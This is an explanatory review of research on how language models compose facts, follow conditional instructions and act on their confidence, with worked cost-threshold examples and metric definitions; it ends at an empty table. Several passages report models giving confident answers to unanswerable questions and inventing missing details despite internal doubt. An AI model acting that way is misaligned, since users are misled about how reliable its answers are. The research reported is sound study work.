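Two explanations proposed in 2026 differ on which part of the process fails, but in both, the model has the intermediate fact and cannot use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, attribute the failure to the upper layers, which should carry out the second step. They trained small eight-layer transformers on 40,000 artificial facts and many two-hop questions. The models learned to answer new questions if the second fact had already served as the second step of a training question, but failed if they had seen that fact only by itself.

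The reason, according to this account, is that answering a single question doesn't teach the upper layers to look up facts. When a model is asked where Hay was born, it can find "Showing" in its lower layers, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. When it is asked where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers find Hay, and the upper layers have to look up the birthplace, which they have never done for Hay. To support this, the researchers showed that a very simple formula could predict the upper layers' final activity for single facts, but predicted it less well for two-hop questions.

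A looped version of the model used the same four layers twice, so that the layers that found the first fact could also look up the second. This raised accuracy from near chance to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions, and to 84% when both were. On sentences based on Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

The looped design may not work under more realistic training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a looped transformer on questions whose intermediate person or thing had never appeared in any two-hop training example. It answered almost none of them. This test was stricter than the earlier study's, in which nearly every intermediate item would have appeared in other two-hop questions. Zhang and Chen then built a looped design that fed the intermediate item to the second pass as if it were a word in the prompt. Two of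 its three versions succeeded almost perfectly when trained only to produce answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the design improved at first and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, blames the form in which the first step delivers its result. Shi fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact 97–100% of the time. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often named the old country's leader, and got only about 30% of such questions right.

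Patching showed that the second step still worked. Shi took a model's activations from reading the name "Japan" in a neutral sentence and inserted them at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting them in the late layers didn't help, because the second step had already begun by then. Fine-tuning had trained the model to produce "Japan" at the end of its computation, but in the middle layers, where the second step gets the country, the phrase still mostly represented the old country.

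Shi then trained the models to have the same activity at the phrase as when they read the country's name. The share of correct answers rose to 62–71%, compared with 51–54% for the models' original knowledge on the same chains.

Shi's explanation is better supported for existing language models. If their upper layers could not look up a second fact, inserting the right country would not have helped so much. Zhang and colleagues' small models had no knowledge beyond their artificial facts, and had never used some of those facts in a second step. When a model is trained on a large part of the internet, most well-known facts appear in its training data in many roles. Each explanation may therefore be correct for the models it came from.

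Most of Shi's evidence concerns facts added by fine-tuning, but a model usually learns a musician's birth year in its original training. One of Shi's experiments did test facts of that kind. When Qwen2.5 7B already knew both parts of a chain, retraining it on the first part with the new method raised its success from 75% to 89%, although this added no information. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. So even a fact from the original training may be stored in a form that the model can state more easily than use. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, correct answers about those records also don't show that the model can apply instructions to them.

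### What writing the fact down fixes

Once a model has written "born 4 August 1901", the year is in the text, as the value was in the task that Thavarasa and Sukumar studied. The model then processes the year again from the first layer, so it no longer matters how late the year emerged or whether its internal form was suitable. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, this written step raised accuracy on the same facts from chance to a good level. Researchers have tried to get the same benefit without the writing, but written reasoning still beat most such methods in the two-hop tests of *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026). The method proposed in that paper came close to matching written reasoning.

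Writing out a misremembered fact does not correct it. A model that wrongly writes "born 4 July 1900" will still apply the instruction faithfully to that date and choose A. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, nearly all the remaining errors came from misremembered facts.

The position of the fact also matters because a model writes from left to right. A birth year can help it choose the section letter only if the year comes first. If the catalogue's form puts the section field before the birth year, the model has to choose the letter before it has written the year, and it may write "Section: A" and "Born: 1901" in the same entry.

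### When a model answers without writing

The companies that run the leading models do not seem to publish rules for when their models skip written reasoning, so users cannot easily predict when it will happen. In some models, developers can switch written reasoning off, which saves time and money, and Detkov and colleagues tested their models with it off. A prompt can have the same effect on a model that has no separate space for reasoning. Balesni and colleagues told theirs to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer". A program that accepts only a letter imposes much the same requirement.

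A model that normally reasons before answering may also answer without reasoning. According to Greenblatt, Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn reasoning off. Greenblatt got around this by writing the start of the model's reply and putting 20 examples with immediate answers in the prompt. The examples greatly reduced how often Gemini models reasoned. Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but notes a small chance that some reasoning took place without being returned. A catalogue prompt that contains twenty finished entries, each with a name and a letter, might unintentionally discourage reasoning in the same way.

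Even a model that reasons at length may not write down the fact the instruction depends on. It could plan the entry on Armstrong, recall his bands and recordings, decide what to leave out, and then choose a letter without ever writing down the year.

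## Whether a model's confidence affects what it does

A model that has recalled Armstrong's year of birth and compared it with 1901 may still be unsure of the result. It could follow the branch that is more likely to be right, follow the other because a mistake there would do less harm, or check first. What it should do depends on how likely the condition is to be true and how much harm each mistake would do. Researchers disagree about whether current models take either into account, and two of the most direct studies, both from 2026, seem to reach opposite conclusions.

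### When the less likely branch is the better choice

Let p stand for P(condition), so that A is the right branch with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Wrongly choosing A costs a, and wrongly choosing B costs b. A is wrong when the condition is false, so the expected cost of choosing it, meaning the average over many such cases, is (1 − p)a. The expected cost of choosing B is pb. A is therefore the better choice when (1 − p)a < pb, which is the same as

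p > a / (a + b).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should take the more likely branch. If one is worse, the threshold changes. Suppose section A of the catalogue goes to the printer tomorrow, while section B stays open for corrections. Correcting a musician wrongly filed under A takes four hours, and correcting one wrongly filed under B takes one hour. Then a = 4 and b = 1, so the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The model from the earlier example gives "before 1901" a probability of 0.3, so it should choose B. The expected correction time is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 hours for B and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 hours for A.

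If section B goes to the printer first, the costs swap and the threshold drops to 0.2. Now the model should choose A, although it thinks that A is probably wrong:

| Cost of wrongly choosing A / B | Threshold | Expected cost of A | Expected cost of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 | B |
| 1 / 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | B |
| 1 / 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | A |

Doctors have long reasoned this way. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that similar probabilities of disease can justify opposite actions, and that a low probability can count as high risk if missing the disease would be bad enough.

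The rule can choose the wrong branch if the probability put into it is wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that with calibrated probabilities, one knows how to move the threshold when the costs change. But a probability that is somewhat wrong still leads to the right choice if it falls on the correct side of the threshold. In the earlier calculation, giving the baptismal record its proper weight lowered the probability of "before 1901" from 0.3 to about 0.04. That correction changes the choice only in the last row of the table, where B becomes the better branch again.

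### When checking is worth its cost

The model may also be able to search or ask the user, at a cost k. If this settles the question, it pays whenever k is lower than the expected cost of the better branch. With a = 4 and b = 1, a check on Armstrong is worth up to 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. With the costs swapped, it is worth up to 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes. In general, checking is the best option when

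k/b < p < 1 − k/a.

Suppose wrongly choosing A wastes four hours, wrongly choosing B wastes one, and checking takes 12 minutes (0.2 hours). The model should check if p, the probability that A is correct, is between 0.2 and 0.95. Otherwise it should skip the check and choose B if p is below that range or A if p is above it.

A check that leaves some doubt is less useful, and can be useless. Suppose that a search gives the right answer about Armstrong 90% of the time. If it returned "before 1901", the probability would rise from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. That is still below the threshold of 0.8, so the model would choose B whatever the search showed. If the search were right 95% of the time, the same result would raise the probability to 0.89 and the model would switch to A. The expected loss after searching would then be 0.7 × 0.05 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.155 hours. The search would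 save 0.145 hours, about half of what a perfect check would save.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) describe the choice between acting and escalating (passing the case on) in similar terms. A model makes a prediction, estimates the chance that it is right, and compares the expected losses from acting and from escalating. The researchers tested several families of models on five kinds of decisions that people had made, including loan approvals and content moderation. The confidence thresholds for acting, as implied by the models' choices, differed markedly between models. Two models that know the same amount about musicians could therefore send the catalogue's editor very different numbers of questions.

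*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) applies the same threshold to a choice between acting and holding back. It describes two ways a model can go wrong even when it is given the penalties for each mistake. The model can change its probability when it makes the decision, or it can misapply the penalties. The models the study started with failed even in this simple setting.

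### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Most experiments test an easier choice, which is whether a model answers a question or abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, which they turned into multiple-choice questions with four options. For example, one question asked who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and the wrong options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion and a Qwen model with 80 billion. The prompts asked for a single number, without written reasoning. The experiment had four phases:

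1. The model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers took its confidence from the token probability of the option it picked, after rescaling these probabilities on a separate set of questions so that they matched accuracy.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the internal activity of one model to make it more or less confident.
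4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold.

The models' confidence in the first phase predicted which questions they would abstain on in the second. Because this confidence came from the first phase, the option to abstain could not have influenced it. For GPT-4o, each additional 0.1 of confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 percentage points. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia's text matched it. Together, all these factors still left a lot unexplained about when GPT-4o abstained, scoring only about 0.14 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1.

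The researchers also calculated an implicit threshold for each model, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

| Model | Right answers when it had to answer | Abstentions when it could abstain | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |

The figure for GPT-4o may be too high. With confidence as the only factor, the study's published coefficients give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Even so, the models clearly had different thresholds. A model with threshold t behaves as if a wrong answer were t/(1 − t) times as bad as a needless abstention. That ratio was 2.9 for DeepSeek and only 0.6 for Gemma. The prompt did not specify how bad either error was. It said only that "It's better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might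 have no correct option, although every question had one.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident with its activity on 25 where it was not. They then added the difference to its activity on 500 new questions, or subtracted it. Without intervention, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. This rose to 66.5% when they pushed it furthest towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% at the opposite extreme. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the intervention mostly affected whether it answered.

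This is the study's main evidence that confidence causes abstention, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers sorted questions into confident and unconfident ones by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining. The pattern they isolated may therefore partly reflect a direct preference for or against abstaining, rather than confidence in the fact. Their estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence has the same problem, because it counts the probability of abstaining as part of the confidence.

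In the fourth phase, the prompt asked the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, to answer if this was above a threshold, and otherwise to choose option 5. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstention in all four models, and the confidence measured in the first phase still mattered. But the models did not apply the stated number exactly. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was roughly

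1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives 46%. If the prompt said to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure, GPT-4o would abstain more often than not on questions where its confidence was 80%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have its turning point at 80%. DeepSeek came closest, at 76%, followed by Qwen at 67% and Gemma at 54%.

### Penalties that models ignored

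Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models respond to the cost of a mistake. Their test, RiskEval, announces a scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ ranges from 0.1 to 100. With confidence c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average, so it is worthwhile only if

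c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is again a/(a + b), where a = λ is the penalty for a wrong answer and b = 1 is the point lost by abstaining needlessly. A model should answer if it is at least 9% sure when λ is 0.1, 91% sure when λ is 10, and 99% sure when λ is 100.

The researchers gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a very difficult test written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The models also stated their confidence. They almost never abstained, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so they rarely abstained because they misapplied the penalty, not because their beliefs changed.

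Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if a program had decided, accepting an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ). These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties, so a score of −0.5 at a penalty of 10 means a loss of 5.5 points per question.

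| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the program's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

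The program improved the score of every model in the study, often by a lot. But a model could have scored 0 by abstaining on every question, and none of the ten reached 0 even with the program. GPT-5-nano came closest, mainly because its stated confidence was so low that the program rejected nearly all its answers. Qwen3-Next stated very high confidence in many wrong answers, and the program accepted them. So the gain shows that the models answered far too often, but not that their stated confidence was a good guide.

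The program did slightly better on GPQA Diamond. Under the same penalties, Gemini 3 Flash scored −0.063 when it made its own decisions and 0.007 with the program. There was little to gain on the school mathematics problems because the models were usually right. GPT-5-nano even scored slightly lower there with the program because it was underconfident.

An earlier study, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), also found that frontier models were "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated the penalties.

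### Why the two studies disagree

In the second phase of the study by Kumaran and colleagues, the models abstained on 27–82% of questions, while those in RiskEval hardly abstained. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this difference. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention as an ordinary option next to the answers and urged caution. RiskEval's prompt mentioned abstention only in the scoring rule and then asked for "your best answer", which a model could take as a request to answer regardless. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to decide based on their confidence and to abstain if it was too low. That prompt made almost no difference, but it still asked for a best answer.

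One of Kumaran and colleagues' results shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. With the explicit-threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. On that prompt, Gemma behaved much like the models in RiskEval. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase, so Gemma's results show what it can do with a well-chosen prompt rather than what it would normally do.

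The choice of models also made the two studies' results look more different. Kumaran and colleagues tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The two studies have no model in common, though both include models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. Neither covers the leading models of late 2026.

The effect of written reasoning is less clear. The models in RiskEval could write before answering, and several were reasoning models, yet they kept answering too. However, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that prompts about costs and accuracy helped mainly reasoning models.

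The questions also differed. When a model answers a multiple-choice question about a fact, its doubt is concentrated in the choice of one token. When it works through a hard exam question in its own words, doubt can arise at any step and may be harder for the model to use. But the difficulty of Humanity's Last Exam can't explain the lack of abstention, since harder questions give a model more reason to abstain.

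Finally, Kumaran and colleagues relied mainly on token probabilities, while RiskEval used verbal confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's decisions might fit its internal probabilities better than the confidence it states. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) supports this. In a game where models could answer a question or delegate it, their decisions mostly tracked the uncertainty in their token probabilities more closely than their self-reported confidence did. But Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after they accounted for token probabilities.

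The choice of measure can explain why decisions don't match stated confidence on particular questions, but not why models didn't respond to the penalties. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 should make a model abstain more often, whatever its true confidence is.

The results may therefore be compatible. A model seems to abstain when its confidence falls below a default threshold, which depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. Stating a threshold in the prompt can change the default, at least with the right wording. If the prompt states a penalty instead, the model has to work out the threshold itself, and it mostly doesn't. Ding and colleagues found something similar with dates, where models followed a rule better when the prompt stated it directly than when they had to infer it.

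To test this explanation, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of prompt. The prompt in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) comes close to combining them, since it states the points for right, wrong and refused answers and offers refusal as a lettered option. In one setting, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, so if refusing earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is at least 89% sure. In another, a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1. A blind guess among four options gains 1.25 points on average, so the model should never refuse. A model with a fixed threshold of 77% would answer too often in the first setting and too rarely in the second.

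### Bets against a stated belief

Betting is closer than abstaining to choosing a branch, because the model has to take one of two sides. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then showed the model a market probability, such as 45.4%, and asked it to bet part of $100 on yes or no. A model should bet on yes if its own probability is above the market's and on no if it is below, so the market's probability plays the same role as the threshold a/(a + b).

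At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side that its stated or token-based probability favored, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Six of the seven models always chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin at similar odds, so arithmetic was not the problem. The bets were not random either, because 85–90% of them stayed the same when the researchers changed the goal that the model was supposed to maximize.

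The model may have revised its estimate before betting, because the betting prompt asked it to form a new one and also showed it the market's. Someone who gave an event a 40% chance could reasonably go higher after learning that other forecasters put it at 45%. The example prompt that Pal and colleagues print may also have pulled some bets towards yes, because it illustrates only a bet on yes, while the coin prompt illustrates a bet on each side. The study therefore shows that a probability a model gives in one conversation is a poor guide to its choice in another, but not that the model ignores its beliefs when it chooses.

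In another experiment, the researchers challenged models' answers, for example by saying they were wrong, and recorded whether the models stood by them. A model that uses its confidence should defend confident answers more often. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means it always does, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

The score could depend heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. When they sampled each answer from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters many times and counted how often the samples agreed, the score on SimpleQA was 0.64, meaning the model mostly defended the answers it was sure of. When they instead asked the model a true-or-false question about its answer and took its confidence from the token probabilities of the reply, the score was −0.89, meaning it did nearly the opposite.

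Better-calibrated models did not reliably bet more consistently either. The correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, but with only seven models, they are weak evidence.

### High confidence in invented facts

Acting on its confidence helps a model only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report the opposite for four small open models. They wrote 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the other half had none because they concerned, for example, the future or people, diseases and publications that don't exist. They asked the models how confident they were, and stated confidence was highest for plausible but invented answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong response, the right one had the higher stated confidence only 28–36% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

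If this were true in general, some fallbacks would do more harm than good. Suppose a model is told to file a musician under C if it is less than 80% sure of the birth year. It would file real musicians under C and imaginary ones under A or B.

But the finding has several limits. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were designed to provoke made-up answers, and few people ask a catalogue about musicians who never existed. Mason and Anand give little detail on how they asked the models for their confidence. One of the tested models also helped grade the responses, although an author who checked 80 of them by hand agreed with 75 of the grades.

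The grading may have produced part of the effect. The correct response to an unanswerable question was to decline, so a model that declined and then reported low confidence would count as being right with low confidence. This would make confidence look misleading even though the model behaved well.

The larger models in the study by Kumaran and colleagues did not show this reversal. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, verbal confidence was higher for the right answer 53–60% of the time, and confidence from token probabilities was higher for it 63–75% of the time. So on ordinary factual questions, verbal confidence seems to be only weakly related to correctness, but not inverted. Overconfidence is a more general problem. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how well models assess themselves, calls it well documented.

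### What carries over to choosing a branch

None of these experiments used an instruction like the catalogue's. Most test whether a model answers or abstains, and the bets are on forecasts rather than remembered facts.

The results apply most directly to fallbacks. To follow the instruction "If you are not sure, file the entry under C", a model has to compare its confidence with a threshold, as in the experiments on abstention. Models can probably do this to some extent, but their thresholds for "sure" will differ. Anthropic's instructions tell Claude to decline to reproduce lyrics if it is unsure of their date, but leave the threshold to Claude. Writing "less than 80% sure" would probably shift the threshold, but not necessarily to 80%.

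In RiskEval, ignoring the consequences of mistakes made models answer too often. A model that ignored them when choosing between A and B would probably take the more likely branch. In the case where section B goes to the printer first, it would file Armstrong under B, with an expected loss of 1.2 hours instead of 0.7. This is an extrapolation, although the failures in the choice between acting and holding back give it some support.

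The experiments on abstention measured confidence in an answer, but a conditional instruction requires confidence about which branch applies, which can be high even when the exact year is very uncertain. A model that applied an 80% threshold to its confidence in the year would file some entries under C even though the right branch was clear. It is an open question whether a model would use its confidence in the year or in the branch.

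The catalogue instruction has no fallback, so a model has to pick an answer, as in the first phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o answered all 1,000 questions in that phase and got 36% of them wrong. When it could abstain, it did so on 57% of the same questions. The cautious wording of the second prompt accounts for some of those abstentions, but many of the first answers must have been guesses that looked no different from the rest.

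## Measuring wrong and inconsistent choices

A model can file a musician wrongly because it misjudges whether the birth came before the cutoff, or because it judges that correctly and then picks the wrong letter. If it judges the condition correctly with probability c and applies the instruction correctly with probability d, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, then

P(right branch) = cd + (1 − c)(1 − d).

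The second term covers the cases in which the model makes both mistakes and they cancel out. Three very different models can therefore get the same score:

| Model's weakness | Judges the condition correctly | Applies the instruction correctly | Files correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 82% | 100% | 82% |
| Application | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Some of both | 90% | 90% | 82% |

A search tool could help the model with poor recall, but not the one that confuses the letters. The weaker a model is, the more the score overstates its ability. If a model gets each step right only 60% of the time, it files 52% of musicians correctly, and almost a third of those correct filings come from two mistakes that cancel out.

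### Separating wrong facts from misapplied instructions

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues at IBM (2024) built a test, *KCIF*, to tell the two kinds of mistake apart. They took multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks and added simple instructions about what to do with the answer. One instruction is a true conditional, which tells the model to add one to the correct answer if it is a number and otherwise print it as it is. Others tell the model to reverse the answer's text, write a number in words, or sort the wrong options.

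Because the options are fixed, a program can list in advance the outputs that particular mistakes would produce. Suppose a question has the options 12, 15 and 20, the correct answer is 15, and the instruction is to add one:

| Output | What probably happened | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Right answer, instruction followed | None |
| 15 | Right answer, instruction ignored | Instruction |
| 21 | Wrong answer, instruction followed | Knowledge |
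| 20 | Wrong answer, instruction ignored | Both |

This method can sort about 80% of errors without a human or an AI judge, but it can't detect mistakes that cancel out. For example, if 16 were also an option, a model that wrongly chose 16 and ignored the instruction would get full marks.

All 19 models did much worse with the instructions than without them, although the prompts told them to reason in writing before answering. These are some of the scores:

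| Model | Gives the letter of the right option | Gives its text | Adds one to a numeric answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 83% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 77% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 81% | 77% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 79% | 78% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59% | 50% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 36% | 16% | 2% |

The comparison is rough, since questions with numeric answers may be harder than the rest. The scoring was also strict, requiring an output to match the expected one exactly apart from details such as spaces and quotation marks. Some models wrote out their reasoning but never gave a final answer. Still, the larger models made relatively few knowledge errors and many instruction errors, so most of their errors came after they had found the answer.

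Models also did worse when the instruction did not apply. For example, "add one if it is a number" should not change an answer that is a word. GPT-4o got 69% of such cases right, compared with 77% when it only had to print the answer's text. Murthy and colleagues call these instructions distractors, but they also test the "otherwise" branch.

*KCIF* is closer to the catalogue instruction than most tests are, because the model has to find the answer before it can act on it. But the model can usually tell whether the condition holds without knowing the answer. If every option is a number, for example, the correct answer must be a number. The exceptions are questions where one option is a number and another is something like "none of these". So the test mostly shows whether a model can carry out an action on an uncertain fact, and gives little evidence of how it chooses between actions. The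 models tested also date from 2024, so the size of the drop may be quite different today.

### Whether confidence reveals a broken instruction

If a model were less confident whenever it had misapplied an instruction, a program could send those cases to a person. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding certain words or ending with a given sentence, and compared six measures of confidence in four small open models, including two versions of Llama 2.

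Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen response that followed its instruction than about a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across the models and measures, the scores ran from 0.43 to 0.61.

The best of these scores came from the probability of the whole response, which tends to be lower for longer texts. Responses that broke their instructions were longer on average, so this measure may have reflected only their length. When Heo and colleagues corrected the measure for length, the same model's score fell from 0.61 to 0.44.

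Verbal confidence had a different problem. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was supposed to rate only whether it had followed the instruction, but its ratings also reflected how good the text was. For example, a model asked to summarize the solar system without naming any planets might write "Objects in space around a star", which follows the instruction but is a poor summary, or it might write a good summary that mentions Earth and Mars. On a scale from 0 to 9, Llama 2's average confidence was 7.0 for poor responses that followed the instruction and 7.4 for good responses that didn't.

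The researchers therefore built a second test with responses of similar length and quality. When the violations were obvious, verbal confidence did better than measures based on token probabilities, and classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did better still. When the violations were subtle, every method performed poorly.

A misfiled musician is probably closer to the subtle cases. "A" and "B" don't differ in length or writing quality, so a measure based on either can't distinguish them. The model can also be unsure about two separate things in the catalogue, the year and the letter. A model that is sure of 1901 but picks the wrong letter would look confident on any measure that concerns only the year. Researchers would have to test a measure on each kind of mistake separately to find out which doubt it detects.

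### Scoring the choice not to answer

*KCIF* treats every question as one that the model should answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested the opposite case, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The questions come from 20 datasets and fall into six groups:

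- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal views
- the context lacks a needed detail
- it is unclear what the user wants

The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Abstaining includes saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty in an answer, or adding a caveat to it. An answer such as "B, though some sources give 1900" would count, even though the model has chosen a branch. So on questions that call for doubt, one minus recall is close to the rate at which the model guesses without flagging its uncertainty.

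The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 were barely better at abstaining than the smallest. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These reasoning models often invented the missing detail, and sometimes gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. A test of unflagged guesses should therefore record doubts in the written reasoning separately from doubts in the reply, because the user may see only the reply.

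On questions whose answers had changed since training, the models that were more often right when they should answer tended to abstain less often when they should not answer. Better general knowledge does not seem to keep a model from stating outdated facts, and may make it more likely to do so.

An AI judge decided whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabeled abstentions and other responses at the same rate, a model that abstained on 95% of questions would score about 84%. The judge's errors could therefore hide small differences between good models.

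Kirichenko and colleagues also label each question by whether a model should answer it. A conditional instruction can change that label, because a model that is unsure of someone's exact birth year may still be sure which branch of the instruction applies.

### Three scores for confidence

None of these scores measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose Model X files ten musicians. It is 90% confident about five of them and gets four right. It is 60% confident about the other five and gets two right.

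Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

For Model X, the gaps are |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Zero is the best possible score.

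The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the filing is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right filing at 90% confidence contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 60%, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. Model X's total is 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better here too.

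Coverage and selective risk measure how a model performs when it acts only above a certain confidence. Coverage is the share of cases on which it acts, and selective risk is the share of those cases it gets wrong. If Model X files all ten musicians, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 40%. If it files only the musicians it is at least 90% confident about and sends the rest to the editor, its coverage falls to 50% and its selective risk to 20%.

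Now take Model Y, which also gets six of the ten right but is 60% confident about every one of them:

| Score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| Selective risk at 100% coverage | 40% | 40% |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 20% | 40% on average |

Model Y is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every filing, so an editor can't use it to decide which ones to check. Model X is overconfident but would help the editor more. Someone who compared the models only by expected calibration error would choose the less useful one.

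The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy is also unreliable for small samples. Five answers can be 80% or 100% right but not 90%, so if a model gives all five with 90% confidence, the gap will be at least 10 points however well calibrated the model is.

For a conditional instruction, researchers should calculate these scores from the probability of the chosen branch. If a model gives Armstrong's birth year as 1901 with 70% confidence and splits the other 30% between earlier years, its answer contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to a Brier score for years. The same answer puts 100% probability on his being born before 1950, so it contributes 0 to a Brier score for that condition. Scoring the year would penalize the model for uncertainty about the year that could not affect the filing.

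### How often two answers disagree

Accuracy and calibration compare answers with the truth. Inconsistency compares them with one another, so anyone can measure it without knowing the right answer. If a model gives "before 1901" a probability P and samples each filing afresh, two independent filings agree when both are A or both are B:

P(agreement) = P² + (1 − P)².

With P = 0.3, two filings of the same musician agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so they differ 42% of the time. Five filings all agree with probability 0.3⁵ + 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

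| P("before 1901") | Two filings agree | Five filings all agree |
|---|---|---|
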